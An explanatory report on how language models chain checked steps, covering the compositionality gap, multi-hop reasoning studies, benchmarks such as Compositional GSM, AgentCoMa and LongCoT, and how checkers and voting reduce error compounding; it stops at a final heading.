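# Compositional search by frontier AI models: how long chains of checked steps differ from single answers

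## What is compositional search?

Compositional search is the search for a sequence of known pieces that together solve a problem, with tests of the pieces or of partial sequences along the way. A programmer does this when joining functions from several libraries and running the test suite after each change, and a mathematician does it when trying one lemma after another until the proof is complete. Language models now do it too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks with language; "frontier" models are the most capable ones of the day. In 2026, an OpenAI model used ideas from number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, which is one sign that compositional search by these models deserves attention (Schneier on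 Security, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, 2026).

Compositional search is looking for a combination of pieces that solves a problem by trying a piece, testing it, dropping it and trying another. The phrase has no settled technical meaning in research on AI reasoning. In computer vision, *Structured Visual Search via Composition-aware Learning* (2020) uses it for finding images by the positions of the objects in them, and *Compositional Sketch Search* (2021) applies the same idea to queries that the user draws by hand. The nearest established term for language models is compositional generalization, which Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) define in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* as "the ability to solve unseen problems by composing familiar ones". That definition also covers a model that writes down the right combination at the first attempt,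 without searching.

### One fact, and five facts in order

"What is the boiling point of ethanol?" is a single-answer question. The grader checks only the short final answer (about 78 °C at sea level), which a model can often produce from recall or a brief derivation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such tests as a prompt, a response and grading logic, and says they were the main way to evaluate earlier language models.

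Now suppose a chemist has a jar of ethanol, water and vinegar, and has to produce ethanol with no water in it. Ethanol's boiling point is still useful, but it is only one of five facts the chemist needs.

| Step | The fact behind it | Test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stir in baking soda | Soda turns the acid in vinegar into a salt that does not evaporate | Indicator paper no longer turns red |
| Boil the liquid and condense the vapour from the top of a tall column | Ethanol boils at about 78 °C, water at 100 °C | The thermometer at the top stays near 78 °C |
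| Stop at about 95 percent ethanol | At that strength the two liquids boil off together, so more distilling gains nothing | A hydrometer, a float that measures density, gives the same reading twice |
| Add dry zeolite beads with very fine pores | The pores let in water molecules and keep out ethanol | White copper sulfate powder, which water turns blue, stays white |
| Pour the ethanol into a dry bottle and seal it | Ethanol draws moisture from the air | The powder still stays white the next day |

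The order of the steps matters. Baking soda and vinegar produce water when they react, so a chemist who adds the soda last wets the ethanol again. If the beads go into the jar before the distillation, they fill up with water and stop working. Each fact in the middle column would make a fair single-answer question, but a person could answer all five correctly and still fail to produce dry ethanol.

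A building block is a fact, lemma, technique, function or tool action that the solver can already use on its own. A chain is a sequence of steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) formalizes these ideas by treating skills as reusable primitives and using a dependency graph to record which skills depend on the results of others. One of its examples is the binary search tree, a structure that keeps numbers in order so that a program can find them quickly. Building the tree takes only one skill, inserting a number, which is repeated for each number. A chain can therefore be long even if every step uses the same skill. The solver building the tree has to repeat that step correctly, while the chemist also has to work out what to do next.

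### Four things a solver needs

To get through the jar problem a solver needs the building blocks, a way to choose among them, accurate execution, and a checker.

A chemist who has never heard of zeolite lacks a building block, and she can't get past 95 percent ethanol however careful she is. A second chemist knows about zeolite but fails to choose it, because the words "ethanol with no water in it" don't make him think of a mineral. A third has the right plan but fails in execution by running the column too hot, so that water comes over with the ethanol. For language models, the corresponding quantity is step accuracy, the probability that a model carries out one step correctly, given the steps before it. A fourth may well have made dry ethanol, but without a hydrometer or copper sulfate she can't tell it from wet ethanol, which is also clear and smells the same.

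Most of these failures have the same visible result, wet ethanol, but the four are worth distinguishing because their remedies have little in common. They may also occur separately in language models. According to *Self-Steering Language Models*, models that struggle to carry out the exact reasoning steps of a problem are often very good at describing how to search for a solution and how to verify one. The paper's method uses this difference by having a "Planner" model write a small program that lays out the search and a group of "Follower" models execute it.

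A checker is anything that tests whether a step or a result is right, such as a proof assistant, a test suite, an experiment or a second model. Anthropic describes checks written in code as fast, cheap and objective, but says they can reject a valid answer in a form the programmer did not expect. A second model handles unexpected forms better, but it may give a different verdict on a second run, and it needs to be calibrated against human graders.

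### Checkers and progress signals

Suppose the chemist at the third step does not know that distillation stalls at 95 percent, so she distils again. The thermometer holds near 78 °C and she carries out the step correctly, but the product is no purer than before.

A progress signal is evidence that a chain is getting closer to its goal, which is different from evidence that its last step is correct. In the chemist's case, the thermometer is the checker and the hydrometer is the progress signal. Only the hydrometer shows that the second distillation made no progress.

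The same gap appears in a purer form in mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a formally written proof only if every inference follows. Its small central kernel does nothing but check proofs. Other parts help people write proofs, and a bug in them does not let a false proof through, because the kernel still checks whatever they produce.

Lean's website shows a proof of Euclid's theorem that for every whole number n there is a prime at least as large as n. The proof lets p be the smallest factor above 1 of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. It first shows that n! + 1 is not 1, so such a factor exists, and then that p is prime. Finally, it shows that p is at least n. If p were less than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore their difference, 1, but no prime divides 1.

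If the proof starts from n! + 2 instead, Lean still accepts the first three steps: the definition, a proof that n! + 2 is not 1, and a proof that its smallest factor p is prime. But n! + 2 is even for every n from 2 upwards, so p is 2, and the last claim, that p is at least n, is false once n reaches 3. Lean found no error in the first three steps because each was correct, but the choice of n! + 2 had already made the last claim impossible to prove.

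Lean does give a partial signal of progress. After each step, a panel called the Infoview shows the current goal and the available facts, so the user can see what is left to prove. But the panel would show the same goal in the doomed proof as in the good one, and the user would have to think about what p is to tell them apart.

If a problem's solution is five steps long and each step has a hundred candidates, there are ten billion possible sequences. In this example, only one of them works.

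- With a test only at the very end, a solver faces 100⁵ sequences, which is ten billion.
- Add a checker that throws out invalid steps, and suppose that half of the candidates are invalid each time. That leaves 50⁵ sequences, still more than 300 million.
- With a perfect progress signal, which picks out the one useful candidate at each step, the solver needs at most 5 × 100 = 500 trials.

The numbers in this example are invented, and real progress signals are never perfect. Still, the checker alone reduces the work in the example by a factor of 32, and the progress signal removes most of what remains.

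Even a flawless check of every step doesn't show that the proven statement is the one people care about. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though it is not the Riemann hypothesis. For high-risk cases, Lean's manual recommends writing the intended statement in a trusted environment and then running a separate tool, the comparator, to test the proposed proof against it.

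### Models, agents and training

A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. Chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats it as a series of partial computations and gives the addition of large numbers as an example. To add 478 and 356, a model can start on the right: 8 + 6 gives 4 and carries 1, then 7 + 5 + 1 gives 3 and carries 1, then 4 + 3 + 1 gives 8, so the answer is 834. These steps form a small chain because each column after the first depends on the carry from the column before.

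A checker can also mislead here. If the model forgets the first carry and then takes 7 + 5 to be 13 in the next column, the two errors cancel and the answer is again 834. A checker that looks only at the answer will pass it. The paper makes the general point that later steps can compensate for wrong earlier ones, and that several different sequences may lead to the same verified result.

A model by itself answers one prompt and stops. It can write out a request to run a program or search the web, but other software has to carry it out. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking actions with tools and reading the results. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and retries. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that many of these words have no universally accepted definition.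 Some engineers use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that executes them. In the broad sense, "harness" means everything in an agent except the model.

The harness can matter a great deal for long chains, and Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation. Many harnesses put the entire history of the work into the model's prompt. As the history grows, the prompt resembles the model's training data less and less, and the model's behaviour gets worse. A harness can avoid this by keeping the long material outside the prompt, giving the model one small, familiar piece at a time, and combining the results with ordinary code. The software then does part of the composing, which makes it harder to say what the model itself can do. As Anthropic points out, a test of an agent is a test of the harness and the model working together.

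The last basic idea is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (mostly called "verifiable" in the literature). A model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the successful attempts more likely. The score may come once, at the end, or after every step. Hugging Face gives the usual names for these, sparse and dense rewards. A single score at the end would give the addition with two cancelling errors the same reward as the one with no errors.

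### The claim and its rival

A model's skill at long chains of steps may vary independently of the knowledge it shows on single-answer questions. If so, two models with equal scores on separate facts may differ widely on a task that combines those facts, and one model may get much better at such tasks without learning any new facts. Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, hold a strong version of this view. They think that frontier models probably have most of the necessary behaviour already, and that the bottleneck is decomposition, meaning how a system breaks a task into parts and hands those parts to further calls of the model. They would therefore rather spend computing power on training models to decompose tasks well than on making them larger. This is a hypothesis, and much of its appeal depends on whether measurements confirm that models already have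 the necessary behaviour.

The rival view is that compositional search is not a separate skill, and that a long chain applies the same knowledge with more computing time. For example, a model that can recall five facts in a second might, given an hour, simply try them in every order. Bengio and colleagues use the term inference-time scaling for giving a system more computing resources while it produces its output, so that it can solve more complex problems.

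Arithmetic partly supports this view. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of independent attempts, the probability of at least one success in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, without any change to the model. But picking out a successful attempt requires a checker. And if the model never proposes the crucial step, its chance of success stays at zero no matter how many attempts it makes.

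Both sides can agree that the system has the knowledge it needs, but they disagree about what else is missing. A comparison could test their views by holding the building blocks and computing time fixed and changing only how the system chooses its steps, through training or a different harness. If success on long chains changes, computing time can't be the explanation. If success rises only when the system gets more time, the rival view that time is what's missing is right or nearly right.

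Such a comparison is hard to run. Two models with equal scores on single-answer questions may still differ in the knowledge and skills they can apply at each step, since a model may be able to recite a fact that it cannot use. A difference in step accuracy too small to show up on short questions may also be enough to determine whether a chain of several hundred steps succeeds. So a sceptic can often attribute a difference between two models' chains to an unmeasured difference in these component abilities.

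## If a model knows every step, can it carry out the whole chain?

Researchers can address the sceptic's objection about unmeasured weaknesses in the parts by testing the same model on both the parts and the whole, and counting only the problems where it gets every part right. Ofir Press and colleagues did this in 2022 with two-part questions. They defined the "compositionality gap" as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers both parts correctly.

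### The compositionality gap

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, give an example that runs from the song "Heartbreak Hotel" to the year 1935. The first part is who recorded the song (Elvis Presley), and the second is when he was born. Researchers call each part a hop. Elvis, the answer to the first part and the subject of the second, is the bridge. The formula is

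gap = (both parts right, whole wrong) ÷ (both parts right)

where each bracket stands for a number of questions. Suppose a model tries 100 questions of this kind. It gets both parts right on 60 of them, and on 36 of those 60 it also gets the whole right. The gap is 24 ÷ 60, or 40 percent. The other 40 questions drop out, so a model can't widen its gap simply by not knowing when Elvis was born.

Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) report in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* that Press's team found the gap did not shrink as the models got larger. Larger models knew more facts but were no better at joining them.

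That result holds only partly for newer models. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on them, using prompts that gave ten worked pairs and required an immediate answer. On four representative tasks, the gap fell from 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 39 percent for the largest (405 billion). But the 405-billion version tuned to follow instructions did no better than the 70-billion model. The bigger change came with models that write a chain of thought before they answer. The gap was 49 percent for GPT-4o and 18 percent for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, and 41 and 31 percent for DeepSeek's pair of models. Khandelwal and Pavlick warn that o4-mini is proprietary, so nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly what made the difference. Still, there is a good general reason to expect written steps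 to help.

### Why it helps to write the steps out

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, it runs its input through the same number of layers however hard the question is. Each layer can build on the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before producing the next token.

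A model that has to answer "1935" at once must therefore find Elvis in one layer and his birth year in a higher one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes studies of models' internals in which the model often retrieves the bridge correctly, but the higher layers don't use it. One plausible reason is that the layers that could have supplied the birth year lie below the one where the model finds Elvis.

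If the model first writes "Elvis Presley", the name becomes part of its input. The computation for the next token then starts again from the first layer, so the second lookup can use every layer. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that written steps let a transformer do more computation in sequence, which increases its effective depth. Similarly, if the model writes down a carry during an addition, it doesn't have to work it out again to get the next digit.

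### Two steps without writing anything

It is hard to test how much a model can do without writing out its steps, because it can get a two-hop question right without taking two hops. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, uses the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended method is to find the year, 1984, and then the host country. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together so often in the training text that the model produces the right country without using any information about the Olympics. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text.

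Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge inside a small Llama 3 model, using a method that translates the contents of each layer into words. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director didn't appear at all, even when the year was right. The method may miss a bridge stored in another form, but the model probably answers some two-hop questions correctly in only one hop.

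Invented facts avoid this problem because no model can have a shortcut for something that did not exist before the experiment. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models, including GPT-4o, trained on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts silently, that is, without writing out the steps, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. They did well on two invented facts when allowed to write out the steps, so they had learned the facts but could not silently use one to reach the other. The success with mixed pairs suggests that transformers can compose facts silently at least sometimes. A real fact may be easier to reach because the model was trained on it in many different sentences.

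In those experiments, the facts were in the model's memory. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test that puts every needed fact in the prompt, so missing knowledge cannot explain wrong answers. Seven short sentences give three people's birth years, link three more people to them with "born in the same year as", and end with a question about when one of the second group was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 percent of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, were right about 50 percent of the time, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated background.

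*ImplicitHop* (2026) tests three large, recent models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) with their written reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplies the facts under invented names, mixed in with 16 decoy chains, all three models correctly answer at least 94 percent of questions of up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi answers 29 percent correctly and the other two do no better than chance. When the models have to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answer only 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions and at most 12 percent of questions with four or more hops, although they know every fact involved. The source of the facts doesn't fully explain these failures, though. On artificial networks of linked nodes, the three models nearly always name a neighbour of the starting node, but they name a node two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time.

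The best closed models appear to be well ahead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5.5's horizon at about 3 minutes for a 50 percent success rate without a chain of thought. The horizon had been doubling every 373 days, with a wide interval of 167 to 691 days, which led to a forecast of about 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has already far exceeded that forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a result in line with a UK AI Security Institute estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone, and reports large gains on tasks that require sequential steps, including multi-hop lookups.

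The exact number of minutes is uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra gets at least 98 percent on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, and a test that a model has nearly maxed out can't show how much further it could go. But the direction of the results is clear enough to rule out the view that language models inherently can't chain steps without writing them out. The number of layers isn't a hard limit either, because a model that runs the same layers several times for each token would get more sequential computation from them and more chances to look up a fact.

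### One school problem feeding another

When a model can write out its steps, the limit on silent computation no longer explains its failures. Hosseini and colleagues tested this case in 2024 with Compositional GSM, which joins pairs of problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school math word problems. The answer to the first problem in each pair becomes a variable, X, in the second.

In the first problem of one pair, there are 27 unicorns left in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. That makes nine Scottish unicorns, six of them female, so X is 6. In the second problem, Peter's locker is X cubic inches and a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's. Zack's locker is therefore 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48.

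The test has 1,200 such pairs. Its measure of the gap differs from that of Press and colleagues:

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

Here S₁ and S₂ are the model's accuracies on the first and second problems when it gets them separately, and S_comp is its accuracy on the pairs. A model that gets 90 percent of each kind right should get 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the pairs right. If it gets only 70 percent of the pairs right, Δ is −11 points. The formula accounts for the ordinary accumulation of errors, but it assumes that failures on the two problems are independent.

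GPT-4o fell only 1.1 points short of its expected score. The cheaper GPT-4o mini, which also scored above 90 percent on the original problems, fell 14.2 points short. The smallest Llama 3 model tested fell short by 27.5 points and a small Gemma 2 model by 37.3. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics solved over 80 percent of a set of difficult high-school competition problems, but less than 60 percent of these pairs of school problems.

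Judging by its arithmetic, the test seems to hold knowledge fixed fairly well, but the control experiments provide better evidence.

Hosseini and colleagues gave the models the second problem on its own, with the correct answer to the first filled in for X, and most did about as well as on the original problems. When the prompt also included the first problem but the second didn't depend on it, accuracy on the second barely changed. Accuracy fell when the second problem needed X, even when the model had already worked out X correctly.

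The models failed mostly at carrying out the steps rather than choosing them, because the prompt already says to solve the first problem and use its answer in the second. They missed words like "each" or "per month" and so left out a multiplication that they would have done in a shorter problem. Writing a program instead of prose raised the small Llama 3 model's score on the pairs by 69 percent in relative terms, but the large one's by only 2 percent.

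### Common sense and arithmetic together

Judging by these results, good models should have nearly closed the gap by the end of 2024. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reopened it by mixing two kinds of step. Each question needs one commonsense choice and one arithmetic operation.

In one question, a garage holds 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. All electrical items belong in a weatherproof cabinet, and the model has to say how many items go in. The answer is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. For the common-sense part alone, the model gets the list without the numbers and has to say which items go in the cabinet. For the arithmetic part alone, the question names the three kinds of electrical item, and the model only has to add up the numbers.

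People wrote all the questions by hand, and the test set contains 180 of these questions. The models could write out their reasoning. The table shows a few of the results, in percent.

| Solver | Both parts right separately | Whole question right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| SimpleRL 32B | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 | 33.3 |
| Non-expert people | 78.9 | 82.8 |

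Over 16 representative models, the average was 80 percent for both parts and 51 percent for the whole, a gap of 29 points. With only 180 questions, a difference of a few points between two models means little, but 29 points is far outside that range. Models trained specially for reasoning had gaps as large as the others. The human volunteers had no gap at all. (Different people answered the parts and the whole, which may be why they scored slightly higher on the whole.)

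Alazraki and colleagues also ran the same models on Bamboogle, a set of two-part factual questions from Press and colleagues. The models got both parts right on 53 percent of questions and the whole question right on 52 percent, a gap Alazraki and colleagues call negligible. But subtracting the two averages hides some failures to combine the parts, because a model sometimes gets the whole right by luck after missing a part, and those cases offset the failures. The models had both parts right in 19 percent of the Bamboogle questions they failed, which is roughly 17 percent by the original formula (0.19 × 48 ÷ 53). The same calculation gives about 45 percent for AgentCoMa. AgentCoMa is still much harder, but a gap remains on plain factual questions.

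The sub-questions and the full problem require the same knowledge here, but the sub-question "which items go into the cabinet?" makes it clear that the items have to be sorted. "How many?" looks like an ordinary sum, and a model that treats it as one will add up everything in the garage and answer 18. So the model probably has the common-sense step available but fails to select it.

Measurements inside two of the smaller models support this reading. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons most relevant to the whole question overlapped by 39 percent with those for the arithmetic part and by only 3 percent with those for the common-sense part. Adding the unneeded numbers to the common-sense part lowered scores only moderately, so question length was not the main cause. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that mixed questions are rare in training data. If so, suitable training might remove much of the gap.

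### Handing over the plan

Liu and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a more artificial setting. They made up two operators, one that replaces words with their opposites and one that swaps their order. Applied together to "Rich Humble", they should give "Proud Poor". The prompt showed examples of each operator separately and of the two combined. Adding more examples of the separate operators usually lowered accuracy. When the number of examples per operator rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 7.5 percent. The models tended to apply only the operator that the prompt showed most often. Worked examples with the intermediate step written out did not reliably help, because the models could still match an operator to the wrong step.

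If choosing is the problem, telling the model which steps to take should fix at least part of it. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, tested this on questions that require facts from two documents, sometimes in different languages. One asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her position as chief of protocol. The researchers excluded every question that a model could answer without seeing both documents.

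Google's Gemma 3 27B had answered both sub-questions correctly in up to 18 percent of the questions it got wrong. Telling it to think step by step helped only a little with these. When Meng and colleagues supplied the two sub-questions in order, the average score on the failures, which measures word overlap with the right answer, rose from about 7 to about 40 out of 100. Much of the difficulty was therefore in breaking the questions down, though many failures remained even when the sub-questions were supplied.

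Their results also include the reverse case. For Chinese questions with documents in other languages, the model couldn't name the bridge in 33 percent of the questions it got right. Removing text from the first document still affected these answers, so the model was using the document in some way. Even so, a correct final answer is weak evidence that a model can do each step when asked.

### LongCoT: when the chain gets long

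The tests discussed so far stop at two steps or a handful. *LongCoT*, a benchmark from 2026, has 2,500 expert-designed problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short statement and an answer that a program or grader can verify. To solve one, a model has to work through a graph of interdependent steps, which takes tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The designers aimed to make each step tractable for frontier models on its own, so that a failure would point to the length and structure of the chain.

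The best score at release was GPT 5.2's 9.8 percent, or about 245 of the 2,500 problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.1 percent. Both models have since had successors, so these scores don't show what GPT-6 Astra or its rivals can do now.

The short statements matter because a model tested on long documents may fail by losing track of what it has read. Here, nearly everything the model has to keep track of is its own work.

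Two invented problems, not taken from the benchmark, show what such a chain can look like. In the first, a list of numbers begins with 2 and 3, and each later number comes from multiplying the previous two, adding 1 and keeping the last two digits. The list continues 7, 22, 55, 11, 6, 67, and the task is to find the 1,000th number. Every step is easy arithmetic, but each number depends on the two before it, so an early mistake will almost certainly make the final answer wrong.

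In the second problem, a knight starts in a corner of a chessboard and has to visit each of the 64 squares exactly once. This takes 63 moves, and a beginner can tell whether any one of them is legal. But a legal move may make another square impossible to reach forty moves later. Almost all the difficulty is in choosing among legal moves, and the solver has to be willing to undo moves that broke no rule.

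Failure on the first problem probably comes from an execution error and failure on the second from a poor choice, but a score for final answers counts them the same. Even the first problem involves some choice. Its list repeats every 84 numbers, so the 1,000th number is the same as the 76th, and a solver who notices this can skip more than nine tenths of the work. A good solver may therefore not take the steps that the designer had in mind.

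LongCoT holds knowledge fixed less strictly than Press and colleagues did. It claims that frontier models can do each step in isolation, whereas Press and colleagues dropped a question whenever the model being tested got one of its parts wrong. "Tractable" also doesn't mean "right every time", so a sceptic could still attribute GPT 5.2's score of 9.8 percent to slight unreliability at ordinary steps.

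*R-Horizon*, another benchmark for long reasoning, instead combines separate problems into interdependent sequences. This makes it easier to measure a model on each problem first and then calculate its expected score on the whole sequence, as Hosseini and colleagues did for pairs. However, the order of the problems is fixed in advance, so the model has fewer choices to make. LongCoT's expert-designed problems may be closer to real research in this respect, but a low score on them is harder to interpret.

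One could separate the two kinds of failure by running the same LongCoT problems unchanged, with the list of steps supplied, and with both the list and correct results for the first half of the chain. If scores rise sharply when the model gets the list, it was mostly failing to choose the right steps. If they rise only when it also gets the intermediate results, it had a workable plan but was failing to carry it out correctly.

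## Why do small errors not ruin every long chain?

Slight unreliability at each step is enough to ruin most long chains. If a model has step accuracy p and the steps are independent, its probability of getting n steps in a row right is

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a chain of 100 steps about 37 percent of the time. At 90 percent accuracy per step, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If every LongCoT problem took 231 steps, a model with 99 percent step accuracy would score 9.8 percent, which is what GPT 5.2 scored.

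Models still finish chains much longer than this. The formula describes a solver that never revisits a step, but a real one can often test a step and redo it.

### What a checker changes

Suppose a model attempts a step, a checker tests it, and the model tries again until an attempt passes. Let r be the probability that the checker passes a right step and w the probability that it passes a wrong one. An attempt is right and passes with probability p × r, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p) × w. The accuracy of an accepted step is therefore

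q = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)w)

If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and a checker passes every right step and 1 percent of wrong ones, then the chance q that a passed step is right is 0.9 ÷ 0.901, or about 99.9 percent. A chain of 100 steps then succeeds about 89 percent of the time. The model retries each step until an attempt passes, so the whole chain takes about 111 attempts on average. Without the checker, it would take 100 attempts and succeed about 0.003 percent of the time.

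Before the check, the odds that a step is right are 9 to 1. The check multiplies these odds by r ÷ w, which is 100 here, so they become 900 to 1.

| Step accuracy | Wrong steps the checker passes | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | no checker | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | no checker | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 1% | 89% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 99% | 89% |

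Errors still compound in a checked chain, but more slowly. The 90 percent model's chance of success drops below one half after 7 steps without the checker and after about 624 with it. To have the same chance of success, a chain ten times as long needs a checker that lets through a tenth as many errors.

The timing of the checks also matters a lot. If the same model writes all 100 steps before the checker tests any of them, it needs about 38,000 attempts, or nearly four million steps, to produce one correct chain. If the checker passes 1 percent of wrong chains, it will have passed about 380 of them by then.

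The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The model is equally accurate at every step, whatever has happened before.
- A new attempt at a step is as likely to succeed as the first one was.
- The checker catches all kinds of error equally well.
- A wrong step that passes ruins the chain, and no later step repairs it.
- A right step never leads to a dead end.

The assumptions mostly make the result too optimistic, except the one about repair, which makes it too pessimistic because a solver can sometimes notice an old mistake and go back to fix it.

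### When a model sees its own mistakes

Having a model repeat the same easy step many times can test whether its accuracy stays constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the total goes from 0 to 40 to 25. The prompt supplies the facts and the order of the steps, so the model only has to execute the steps.

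All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The accuracy of individual turns fell as the runs went on. (A turn counted as right if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong.) The cause could have been the growing length of the prompt or the buildup of the model's own errors in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

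Both explanations were partly right. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, although this drop nearly disappeared in models with over 200 billion parameters. More errors in the history lowered accuracy further, even in these models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a language model to produce a likely continuation of its prompt, so a prompt full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

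Qwen3 models that think before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. It isn't clear why. Reinforcement learning may have trained them toward right answers instead of likely continuations. Or the earlier errors may not have affected them because the prompt left out their reasoning from previous turns, so they worked on each turn afresh.

Thinking also allowed much longer chains within one answer. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed when asked to add more than six numbers at once. With thinking, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean that each step was about 99.99 percent accurate, after any corrections it made while thinking. These models are from 2025, so the results are useful for comparing thinking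 with not thinking but are a poor guide to the limits of current models.

Because of self-conditioning, the harness for a checked chain should probably delete rejected attempts from the prompt, since leaving them in may make the next attempt less accurate than the first. Sinha and colleagues got better results by showing a model only its most recent turns. Dropping older turns is safe with a running total, where the last total contains everything the model needs, but a proof may depend on a lemma from two hundred steps earlier.

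### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took the deletion of history to its extreme. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

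Every move came from a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that answers without lengthy reasoning. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The system sampled each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and it had no checker to test whether a move was right.

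In the worst case, all wrong answers agree with one another. The probability that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is then

pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Requiring a lead of k votes raises the odds that an answer is right to the power k, while a checker multiplies them by a fixed factor. GPT-4.1 mini got on the order of one in a thousand short answers wrong. If the rate were exactly one in a thousand, the odds that a single answer is right would be 999 to 1, and a three-vote lead would raise them to about a billion to one. The probability that all 1,048,575 moves are right would then be 99.9 percent, compared with 35 percent for a two-vote lead and practically zero for a single vote.

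The system made every move correctly, which refutes the claim that a language model with any fixed error rate must fail after some thousands of steps. Preventing that failure takes a modest amount of computation, because the lead in votes required at each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A chain a thousand times as long needs a few more votes per step.

The result is much weaker evidence about search, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the plan in the prompt and tested only its execution. A few lines of ordinary code would solve the same puzzle. Voting also depends on recognizing when two answers are the same, which is easy for a move such as "disk 1 to peg 3" but much harder for two paragraphs of a proof.

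The voting formula assumes that errors are independent, but here they weren't entirely. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers included long or badly formatted answers. The system therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, on the theory that an overly long answer is probably a sign of faulty reasoning. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

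### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

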